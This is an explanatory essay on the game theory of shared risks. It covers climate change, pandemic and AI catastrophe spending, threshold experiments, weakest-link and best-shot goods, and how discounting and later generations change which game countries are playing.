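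Cleaner air works in a similar way. Burning coal, oil and gas releases soot and other pollutants that damage the hearts and lungs of people nearby, and a country that burns less gets most of that benefit itself, within a few years. Suppose closing a coal plant costs $60 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, and the cleaner air is worth $50 a tonne in better health. The net cost is $10 a tonne, so even the country that counts only $14 a tonne of climate damage would gain by closing the plant.

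But the health benefit depends on the measure. It is large for closing a coal plant next to a city and close to zero for a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air. A government could also fit filters to the plant's chimneys, which would clean the air without reducing carbon dioxide. If filters would bring the same health benefit for $15 a tonne, closing the plant saves the country $15 a tonne, not $50, and the net cost is $45.

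### Pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States spends far too little on preventing sudden catastrophes, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

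Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the government could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
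2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety measures. At the lowest value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

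About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package is therefore worth its cost even if the benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would lower the risk, which nobody can measure. They defend the figure of 0.1 points by arguing that the measures need only prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand ways the decade might go. On their cautious assumptions, the package would have to lower the risk by at least 0.062 points to break even.

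The argument about pandemics needs less guesswork. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1 per cent. Cutting that risk to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

The prisoner's dilemma returns when measures are more expensive. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that, like the original package, lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that share the cost. Smaller countries face the dilemma at lower prices. A country with 33 million people and the same value per life would gain about $65 billion from the original package, so it would not pay $400 billion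 for it.

Jones's work on AI, which Leigh cited in his lecture, also leaves future generations out. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year and policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so V is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and η at 0.01, which Jones considers low, the result is 1.8 per cent of national income.

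Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, AI poses a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove a quarter of it. A society should then spend 15.8 per cent of its income every year. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the share falls to 8.3 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and the average was 8.1 per cent, which is the "above 8 per cent" that Leigh quoted. In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The best level of spending depends heavily on how much AI risk a given amount of money would remove, which nobody knows.

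The value of spending also depends on who spends. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety for a society that decides as one. A country with a tenth of that society's income would get only about 30 cents of that benefit, less than the dollar it spent, so it would spend nothing on its own.

### When a country leaves its own gains untaken

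If a measure costs a country less than the country gains from it, whatever other countries do, free riding cannot explain why the country does not take it. A treaty that penalised free riders might still push it to act, but so might any other penalty, and the treaty would not be solving a prisoner's dilemma.

A government also acts on the payoffs it expects, which may differ from the true ones. Bilal and Känzig's estimates date only from 2024. A government that had relied on the conventional figure of $22 could have left a $100 measure undone because it hoped others would pay, even if the true figure was $226. That does not excuse failing to take measures that cost nothing or less than $22. It is also a weak excuse for not adopting Shulman and Thornley's package, because American agencies already use the same values of life when they regulate roads and pollution.

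When a country fails to take measures that would benefit it even if it acted alone, other explanations, such as distributive conflict, fit better than free riding. Success can also be hard to see. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh says that a government that prevents a disaster "may succeed by ensuring that nothing dramatic happens", which wins few votes. Free riding may still explain inaction on measures that cost more per tonne than the domestic cost of carbon but less than the social cost. For a small country, these may be most of the measures worth taking.

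## Catastrophic thresholds, and risks decided by the weakest or the best effort

In the ten-player game, each chip brings the same benefit as the last, but parts of the climate may not respond so evenly. Past some amount of warming, a large ice sheet could start to collapse, and later cuts in emissions might not stop it. A threshold is the level of total effort below which a catastrophe happens or becomes likely. It changes the players' incentives because someone who holds back may bring disaster on themselves as well as everyone else.

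### A catastrophe in the ten-player game

Barrett and Dannenberg built a threshold into their game. Each player can still buy ten chips at €0.10, which stand for ordinary cuts in emissions, but can also buy up to ten more at €1 each, which stand for expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip still pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, but unless the group buys at least 150 chips, every player loses €15.

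There are only 100 cheap chips, so the group needs some of the expensive ones. If all ten players buy 15 chips, each pays €1 for the cheap ones and €5 for the expensive ones and receives €7.50, a gain of €1.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 saves €6 but leaves the group with 135 chips. That player receives €6.75 and loses €15, a net loss of €8.25. Buying 15 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

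Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium. If the other nine buy no chips, the tenth player can add at most 20, and would spend €11 on them and still lose the €15. The table shows how the tenth player's best choice depends on what the others buy.

| Chips the other nine buy | Best number for the tenth player | Result of that choice | Result of buying none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −€15.00 | −€15.00 |
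| 129 | 0 | −€8.55 | −€8.55 |
| 130 | 20 | −€3.50 | −€8.50 |
| 135 | 15 | €1.50 | −€8.25 |
| 140 | 10 | €6.50 | −€8.00 |
| 150 | 0 | €7.50 | €7.50 |

Without the catastrophe, holding back was better by €0.50 whatever the others did, but with it, holding back is worse by almost €10 if the others buy 135 chips.

Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt, after a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755. A band of hunters can catch a stag only if every hunter stays at his post, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to stay if he trusts the others and to go after the hare if he doubts them, which makes the stag hunt a coordination game. Promises to cooperate are enough if everyone believes them, because each hunter then wants to keep his own, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma such promises are worthless unless something enforces them.

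Some temptation to free ride remains. The last row of the table shows that if nine players cover the whole 150, the tenth does best to buy nothing. The group can split the 150 chips in many ways, and some of the unfair splits are also equilibria, but fifteen each is the split that everyone can guess.

The catastrophe also has to be bad enough. A player who buys none instead of 15 saves €6 and loses €0.75 in returns, so the catastrophe must cost each player at least €5.25 to give a self-interested player a reason to buy 15. The group gains from reaching the threshold once the loss exceeds €2.50 each. If the loss were €4, all the players would gain by avoiding it, but they would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if they knew exactly where the threshold was.

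### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One per cent of a €15 loss is €0.15, and the chip also pays its usual €0.05, so it is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The remaining chips cost €1 each, so the dilemma returns. A cheap chip would be worth buying inside this range, but all the cheap chips together only bring the group to 100. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, which would cost each player €1 overall, compared with €15 if nobody bought any, but self-interested players buy none.

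Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Ten groups played under each of four conditions. In the first, the threshold was exactly 150 and the loss exactly €15. In the second, only the loss was uncertain, and could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, only the threshold was uncertain, and could be anything from 100 to 200. In the fourth, both were uncertain. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, which were non-binding. After the purchases, a spinning wheel on the screen determined any uncertain values.

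Groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe 18 times out of 20. Each failure came from one person who bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Groups that did not know the threshold failed all 20 times. Sixteen bought no more than 100 chips, and the other four reduced the chance of catastrophe to between 80 and 93 per cent but lost when the wheel was spun. In the two basic conditions, groups bought an average of 151 chips when they knew the threshold and 77 when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, as one would expect, since even a loss of €10 is well above €5.25.

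Perhaps the most worrying part of the result is that groups facing the unknown threshold pledged about 158 chips in total but bought 77. Many players later said they had used their proposals and pledges to coax others into buying more. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

The theory made one wrong prediction, that players facing an unknown threshold would buy nothing. Only about 30 per cent bought nothing, and slightly more players bought exactly the ten cheap chips. This sacrifice reduced gradual damage but could not prevent the catastrophe unless others bought more.

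How exactly would the players need to know the threshold? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out an answer and tested it. If the threshold lies in a range R chips wide, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R and so is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. The last chips cost €1. Players will therefore buy them only if

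R ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

| Threshold | Worth of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | the whole €15, if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the new evidence is in the three rows between them. It fits the theory well. No group succeeded when the width of the range doubled from 10 chips to 20.

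By the same formula, cooperation can survive a wider range of possible thresholds when the loss is larger. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, buying the last chips would pay even when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Extinction is a far worse loss than any that economists usually assign to climate change, so a government that gave it full weight might act despite great uncertainty about the threshold. But the formula depends on the loss as the deciding government sees it, and much of the harm would fall on people not yet born. Laboratory experiments cannot settle the matter either, because players can lose only a limited amount. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player €31 in all.

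Scientists' estimates of real thresholds span wide ranges. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one that puts the danger point for the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and the concentration has already passed the lower figure. They take their model to suggest that countries could agree that 350 is the best limit and still end up above 550. Better science might narrow the range, for example by detecting that a system near its tipping point has become less resilient. But such warning signs can be false alarms or fail to appear. They may also come too late, because the surest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it.

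Some of the uncertainty may be deliberate. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) describes misinformation as a second, and arguably more pressing, source of doubt about thresholds. If cooperation depends on a narrow range for the threshold, an industry that gains from inaction can weaken cooperation by making the range look wider, without persuading anybody that the danger is unreal.

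### Games played over many rounds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players made one decision for money. Most threshold experiments instead follow a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published in 2008. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 per cent version, most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at 90 per cent.

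Not all these failures should be read as free riding. If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has a chance of keeping €40, which is worth €36 on average when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, the groups that paid little did what was best for them collectively. At 50 per cent, the two outcomes are worth the same on average. (*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models playing such a game, has the same dividing line of one half.) Only the 90 per cent version shows groups failing to get something that all their members should have wanted.

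Later groups have often done better at that version. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people in Australia play it, with proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that failed were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money, and 90 per cent of the groups with a known target of $120 reached it. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups aiming for 120 tokens contributed 121.9 on average, and exposing players to an additional risk changed that average by less than a token. Communication seems to be part of the reason. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that it left genuine free riders unmoved but helped the more generous players to carry on when their group fell behind.

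Hurlstone and colleagues also tested uncertainty about the target. For 30 of their 40 groups, the target could be anything from $0 to $240. After five rounds, ten of these groups received an unexpected warning that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten that it lay between $108 and $132.

| What the group knew about the target | Average paid in | Payment that would have been best for the group | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
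|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | $107 | 42% |
| Later narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | $156 | 38% |
| Later narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | $132 | 61% |

The second row does not really support Hurlstone and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty undermined cooperation. In their model, a group acting entirely in its common interest would have paid in $107 and had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and real groups came close to both figures. Purely self-interested players would have paid in about $11 in total. So the groups in that row cooperated almost fully, but they still usually lost, because making sure of meeting a target that might be as high as $240 would have cost more than it was worth.

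The warnings are better evidence of a collective failure, because they made it worth paying more and the groups did not pay enough. Under the narrow warning, $22 from each player, or $132 in total, would have made everyone safe, but most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 each, and only two of the ten reached $132. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance, although the rise in payments was statistically significant.

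Damage along the way might also work as a warning. Milinski and Innocenti tested this in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, with 540 students playing the £120 version of the game. In two-thirds of the groups, players lost money after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the group had fallen behind schedule. For half of these groups the loss was always £1 a player, and for the rest it rose from £1 to £4, £8 and then £16.

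Most groups suffered at least one of these losses, although avoiding them would have cost nothing extra, since the money counted towards the final target anyway. Payments rose just before a possible loss and fell afterwards, and groups facing losses reached the target about as often as groups that faced none. Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to a steady minority of free riders, about 35 per cent of the players, whom they call extortioners. Players' behaviour in the first round was a good predictor of how much they paid overall. The other players mostly covered the shortfall unless their group had too many free riders.

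That label is harsher than the evidence supports. Anyone who paid less than £20 counted as an extortioner, even a player who paid £18, and a low payment does not show that the player planned to make others pay. Part of the link between extortioners and failure is also arithmetic, because the target is harder to reach when more people pay less than their share. The finding that repeated losses did not raise the success rate does not depend on the label. If governments react as the students did, worsening floods and heatwaves will bring bursts of effort but little lasting change.

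Inequality raises the question of who covers a shortfall. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once everyone was free to choose, the rich still paid much less. Pledges helped greatly, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. Poorer players also bore a disproportionate share of the burden in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*.

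Outside influence can raise or lower a group's cooperation. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played five rounds in groups of about five. In each round, some players talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds between a first choice and a final one. Assistants that urged people to contribute increased both contributions and success rates, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for contributing less had a larger and much longer-lasting effect.

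The players' starting point matters because, in the model in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a fixed contribution helps its giver only if it brings the group to its threshold. Suppose five of eight players must contribute, and each player is certain to lose 2 units of money if the group fails. If each of the other seven contributes with probability x, the expected gain from contributing is 2 × 35x⁴(1 − x)³, where 35x⁴(1 − x)³ is the chance that exactly four of them contribute. At x = 0.5 the gain is about 0.55, which is more than the contribution costs in the paper's examples (0.1 to 0.3). At x = 0.1 it is about 0.005, so contributing does not pay. At x = 0.9 it is about 0.05, and contributing again does not pay, because the others will probably reach the threshold without help.

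A population that starts with few contributors therefore moves towards having none, while one that starts with more can settle at a mix of contributors and free riders. Wang and colleagues also let the risk and the cost of contributing grow as people stop contributing. In their model, the state with no contributors, maximum risk and maximum cost is always stable, even when other outcomes are possible.

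### How closely the games match climate policy

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 sources that use games to study cooperation on climate change. Threshold games were the most common type, with 67 studies. The review describes seven ways the games differ from the real problem, and a few of these matter a lot for the question of free riding.

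The first difference is that most of the games set a fixed target, usually a known one, and impose a single loss at the end if players miss it, whereas real climate damage has already begun and is getting worse gradually. Scientists have not identified the 1.5°C and 2°C limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement as points where damage suddenly jumps. A country that helps the world to miss one of them by a tenth of a degree therefore cannot expect the sudden loss that players suffer when they stop at 149 chips, one short of the target.

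The players' task also differs from cutting emissions. In 107 of the studies, they cooperated by giving money, usually to a common pot. Most people add to climate change by heating a house or driving to work, and they can help by doing less of something they enjoy. Only 38 studies treated the harm as a side effect of other decisions. In one experiment that Martin and colleagues cite, people contributed effort instead of money, and contributions were lower and free riding was more common. The usual design may therefore make people look more cooperative than they are.

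In 148 studies, the players began with no history of cooperation or failure, whereas governments start from decades of doing too little. This difference could matter more than it seems if Wang and colleagues are right that the starting level can decide where a group ends up. The studies also mostly tested the wrong people. Students were the only participants in 92 studies, and only 21 drew on groups such as policymakers or people who work in affected industries.

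Perhaps the most damaging evidence comes from two studies that compared people's behavior in a game with how much they gave to buy real carbon credits. Martin and colleagues conclude that cooperation in a game may poorly predict cooperation on the climate.

They still think threshold games suit treaty negotiations fairly well, since negotiators do set collective targets and make pledges. That seems right for the logic of the negotiation. In the experiments, people who know where the threshold for disaster lies and can talk to each other usually avoid it, but they tend to fail when its location is uncertain. The experiments give much less reason to expect a government to do the same. A minister spends other people's money and has to face the coal industry, unlike a student who spends her own €11 and answers to nobody.

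### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

In every game so far, the players' efforts are added together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. His example was a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds least. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. The opposite extreme is a best-shot good, such as defence against a single missile, where one successful interception is enough however many others miss.

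There is little free riding when protection depends on the weakest link. Suppose each metre of height costs every islander €1 million to build and saves each of them €3 million if the whole dike is built that high. An islander who builds a metre less than the rest saves €1 million and loses €3 million, while one who builds higher than the rest wastes money. Any common height, including zero, is therefore an equilibrium, and the islanders are in a stag hunt.

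This is harder in larger groups, though. If each of ten people does their part with 95 per cent probability, all ten will do so about 60 per cent of the time. With 190 equally reliable countries, the chance is well below one in a thousand. A different problem arises if one islander lives on a hill and would gain only €0.5 million per metre. That person will build nothing, and it makes sense for the others to pay for the missing stretch rather than punish the hill-dweller for free riding.

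Eradicating a disease is the standard case of a problem decided by the weakest effort, and Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) treats smallpox this way. As long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones eliminate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Countries that then stopped vaccinating saved money every year, so the campaign could succeed without everyone sharing the cost fairly.

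Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, and it is the main example in Barrett's book. One country with a suitable spacecraft can protect the whole planet. If the expected damage to that country alone exceeds the cost of the mission, it should launch whatever others do, and their free riding does no harm. Judging by Shulman and Thornley's calculation for other catastrophes, a large country could quite easily be in this position. Best-shot goods go unprovided when no single country gains enough to pay for them, or when each capable country assumes that another will act. An asteroid small enough to threaten only one region is harder to deal with, since the countries able to stop it may not be the ones in danger, and a mission that falls short could move the point of impact to another country.

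Climate change depends mainly on total emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A cheaper battery, by contrast, is close to a best-shot good, since every country can use the best design that anyone invents. Reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere might need only one willing country, which raises the worry that a government could act against other countries' wishes.

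Antibiotic resistance combines all three problems. Barrett and Dannenberg give it as an example of a threshold problem, because a disease may become resistant once use of a drug passes some level. Overfishing has the same structure, and so does space debris, because collisions could multiply until an orbit becomes unusable. Resistance is also a weakest-link problem, because resistant microbes travel, and careful prescribing in most countries can fail if one country sells the drugs freely. Developing new antibiotics depends on the best effort, since a new drug would help patients everywhere no matter who discovered it. A treaty to cut total use, money for health systems in the countries with the poorest controls, and prizes for new drugs would each address a different part of the problem. Only the treaty faces the ten-player dilemma in its plain form.

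Classifying the gradual loss of human control to AI is more speculative. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* lists the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among collective-risk dilemmas, meaning games like Milinski's. Gradual loss of control fits if there is a point after which people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed over. Each firm or ministry adds a little to the total, as with emissions. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and argue about a threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million, but nobody has an agreed measure of how much control people have given up, let alone a range for the threshold. By Barrett and Dannenberg's reasoning, this would therefore be a prisoner's dilemma unless the actors feared the loss enormously.

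A sudden loss of control looks more like the dike. If one careless developer could cause it, the precautions of all the others would not prevent it. Research on how to keep AI systems under control is closer to a best-shot good, provided that every developer can and does use the results. The need for every developer to use them makes safety depend on the weakest link again, because even the best method has no effect on a system whose developer leaves it out.

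## Delay, and costs that fall on people not yet born

In nearly all the games so far, players chose once or over a few rounds and were paid soon afterwards. Governments set climate policy every year, which gives them repeated chances to reward and punish one another. But much of the benefit from cutting emissions comes decades later, when many of the people who paid for the cuts will be dead.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

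Suppose the ten players repeat the basic chip game and all follow GRIM, under which a single defection ends cooperation for ever. Each player nets €4 a round while everyone buys all ten chips. A player who holds back gets €4.50 once and then nothing, because the others stop buying.

How much the later rounds matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of €1 in the next round. It is less than 1 if the game might end before then, or if the player would rather have money sooner. As in the two-player game, steady cooperation is worth the gain per round divided by 1 − δ, so nobody gains by holding back if

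4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4.50, which means δ ≥ 1/9

Holding back gains a player €0.50 once but loses them €4 in every later round, so contributing is worthwhile for players with a discount factor of at least 1/9. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, €1 next year is worth about €0.97 today, which is a discount factor of 0.97. If players chose only once every 74 years, the factor would still be about 1/9.

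So in theory, countries could sustain cooperation without a world government, but the threat is the weak point. After one defection, the other nine could carry on buying chips and net €3.50 each, but GRIM requires them to give that up for ever. They would all be better off forgiving the defector, and a player who expects forgiveness has little to fear from defecting. The calculation also assumes that the chips pay out in the same round that players buy them.

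### When the benefits come decades later

Now suppose each player still pays €1 for chips today, but the chips pay out years later. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the €5 that each player gets from full cooperation is worth €1.14 today if it comes in 50 years and €0.85, less than the chips cost, if it comes in 60.

Delay also weakens the threat that keeps players cooperating in a repeated game. Let D be the value today of €1 that arrives when the chips pay out. Steady cooperation brings each player 5D − 1 a round, while a player who holds back gets 4.5D once. GRIM sustains cooperation only if (5D − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.5D.

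| Delay before the chips pay out | Value today of the €5 | Net gain if everyone buys | Lowest δ at which GRIM works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5.00 | €4.00 | 0.11 |
| 20 years | €2.77 | €1.77 | 0.29 |
| 40 years | €1.53 | €0.53 | 0.61 |
| 50 years | €1.14 | €0.14 | 0.86 |
| 60 years | €0.85 | −€0.15 | None |

Players who choose every year and have a discount factor (δ) of 0.97 could still cooperate with a delay of 50 years. If they chose only once a decade, cooperation would fail at delays longer than about 46 years.

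Beyond about 54 years, the €5 is worth less than the €1 it costs. The living group would then refuse to buy chips even if everyone else paid. They are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because they don't prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A treaty that punished free riders would not help, because nobody would want to sign it.

The 54-year limit depends heavily on the discount rate. It falls to 33 years at 5 per cent and rises to about 160 at 1 per cent. Some people think a society should not discount the future merely because it is later. *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that because generations overlap, a society that always treats everyone alive as equals must end up treating later people as equals too, even if each individual is impatient about their own life. With no discounting, €5 in 60 years is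 well worth €1 today, and the players are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

Real climate damage is spread over time. Some of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes within a few years, and Bilal and Känzig's high estimates for the United States and Europe are based on losses that peak within a decade of a warm year. The rest continues almost indefinitely. If people now alive cared only about the part of the €5 that reached them, they would refuse to pay if it were €0.80 and would be in a prisoner's dilemma if it were €2.

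### Passing the cost to later generations

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks this conflict between generations matters more than the one between countries. Gardiner (2006) points out in *A Perfect Moral Storm* that the usual analysis treats each country as if it represented its citizens in perpetuity. If governments instead favour the people now alive, those people enjoy cheap energy while later generations bear most of the damage, and each new generation faces the same temptation. He calls this intergenerational buck-passing.

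Stephen Gardiner compares the prisoner's dilemma with a "pure intergenerational problem", in which the generations do not overlap. Suppose each generation could pay €1 per person to spare the next one €5 per person in damage. If they all pay, every generation loses €1. If none pays, the first loses nothing and every later one loses €5. So every generation except the first prefers that they all pay. But whatever the others do, each generation saves €1 by not paying.

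In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would gain if all cooperated. When the harm from inaction falls on later generations, the first generation would lose by cooperating, so it has no selfish reason to start. The second has no selfish reason either, because it has already suffered whatever damage the first one left, and its own sacrifices would benefit only the third.

The usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma don't work either. Players can agree to penalties that make free riding unprofitable, and Gardiner regards the lack of such penalties as largely a practical obstacle. But later generations cannot punish an earlier one, bargain with it or return a favour, because they don't exist when it decides. GRIM would not help. If the fifth generation stopped contributing because the fourth had not contributed, the fourth would be dead and only the sixth would suffer.

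Delay also makes the problem worse for whoever inherits it. New coal plants and pipelines raise the cost of cutting emissions later. Gardiner imagines a generation that has to emit more to protect itself from the dangerous climate it inherits, which harms the people after it. He cites an estimate by the geophysicist David Archer that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years.

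One generation's effort to prevent extinction is worth little unless later generations keep it up. If the risk is r per century, the chance that humanity survives N centuries is (1 − r)^N, which at 1 per cent is only about 37 per cent over a hundred centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore calls existential risk an intergenerational coordination problem. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he considers a target risk of one in a million per century. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to reduce theirs to zero to make up for it. Nobody alive now can monitor those generations or hold them to a promise.

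Gardiner also suspects that the prisoner's dilemma is popular partly because it is convenient. It directs attention to whether other countries will do their share, and away from what the living owe to later generations. Countries would agree on deep emissions cuts if they counted all their future citizens, but would probably agree on much smaller ones if they counted only the living. They could keep that weaker agreement perfectly and still leave most of the harm to their descendants. A treaty could therefore end free riding without solving the problem between generations.

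This is a good argument about what selfish generations would do, but it doesn't show that governments are selfish in this way. Gardiner thinks a bias towards living people best explains the weakness of the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions. A prisoner's dilemma between countries or a strong coal lobby could also have produced a weak treaty.

### The argument over which game fits

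In *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy* (2013), the economists Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad went through the 144 possible games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. They found that 25 could describe climate negotiations, including the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and games with no conflict at all.

Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, reports that DeCanio and Fremstad thought a coordination game was entirely consistent with the science, since climate change might threaten civilisation itself. If so, the main barrier to an agreement may be that leading governments haven't grasped how serious the risk is. Gardiner objects that DeCanio and Fremstad assume countries get no economic or geopolitical advantage from all polluting rather than all cutting emissions. That assumption rules out buck-passing to future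 generations from the start, because it excludes the advantage living people get from cheap energy.

The same article responds to the philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler, who had criticised Gardiner for looking for a single game to describe the whole problem. They preferred to use different games for different aspects of it. In their view, the stag hunt explained why cooperation is hard to start, and the prisoner's dilemma explained why it is hard to maintain. Gardiner agrees that different aspects may need different games, but insists that one aspect cannot be a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma at the same time.

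He also doubts that the stag hunt fits. If governments care mainly about living people, the weak agreements they have already made may be the outcome they most want. If they cared properly about later people, they might find the present course so dangerous that they would cut emissions whatever other governments did, and so would face no dilemma. He rejects the phrase "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma" because the two problems differ too much in structure and call for different policies.

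Gardiner seems to me to be right that climate science alone cannot settle which game countries are playing, because the answer depends on whose losses a government counts. Even the time at which a disaster arrives can change the game. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold of 150 chips, a player who buys none instead of 15 saves €6 and loses €15.75, mostly through the catastrophe. Suppose that the catastrophe and the chips' returns both come later, at the same 3 per cent discount rate:

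- Up to about 33 years away, the €15.75 is still worth more than €6 today. Each player wants to buy 15 chips if the others do, so this is a stag hunt.
- Between about 33 and 45 years away, each player gains by holding back, but they would all still be better off if everyone paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- More than about 45 years away, the players would rather accept the catastrophe than pay to prevent it.

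DeCanio and Fremstad's conclusion is therefore most plausible for a disaster that people now alive expect to see, and Gardiner's for one that will come after they die.

### Overlapping generations and concern for descendants

Real generations overlap. Many children born this year will probably be alive in 2100, so some people alive today have a selfish stake in the climate then. The old also depend on the young. The philosopher David Gauthier, who bases morality on agreements for mutual advantage, used this overlap to answer the charge that his theory permits the living to use everything up. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, explains that the charge arises because the living gain nothing by saving for later people, and later people cannot threaten them.

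Because generations overlap, the young could threaten to withhold pensions from old people who didn't pay to protect the climate when they were working. Each working generation would then have a selfish reason to pay, even if most of the benefit went to people born after its death. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) explored this link between social security and goods that benefit later generations. But like GRIM, the arrangement works only while everyone expects it to last, and it would require a government to deny money to pensioners, who vote. Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates his picture but doesn't think it solves the basic problem.

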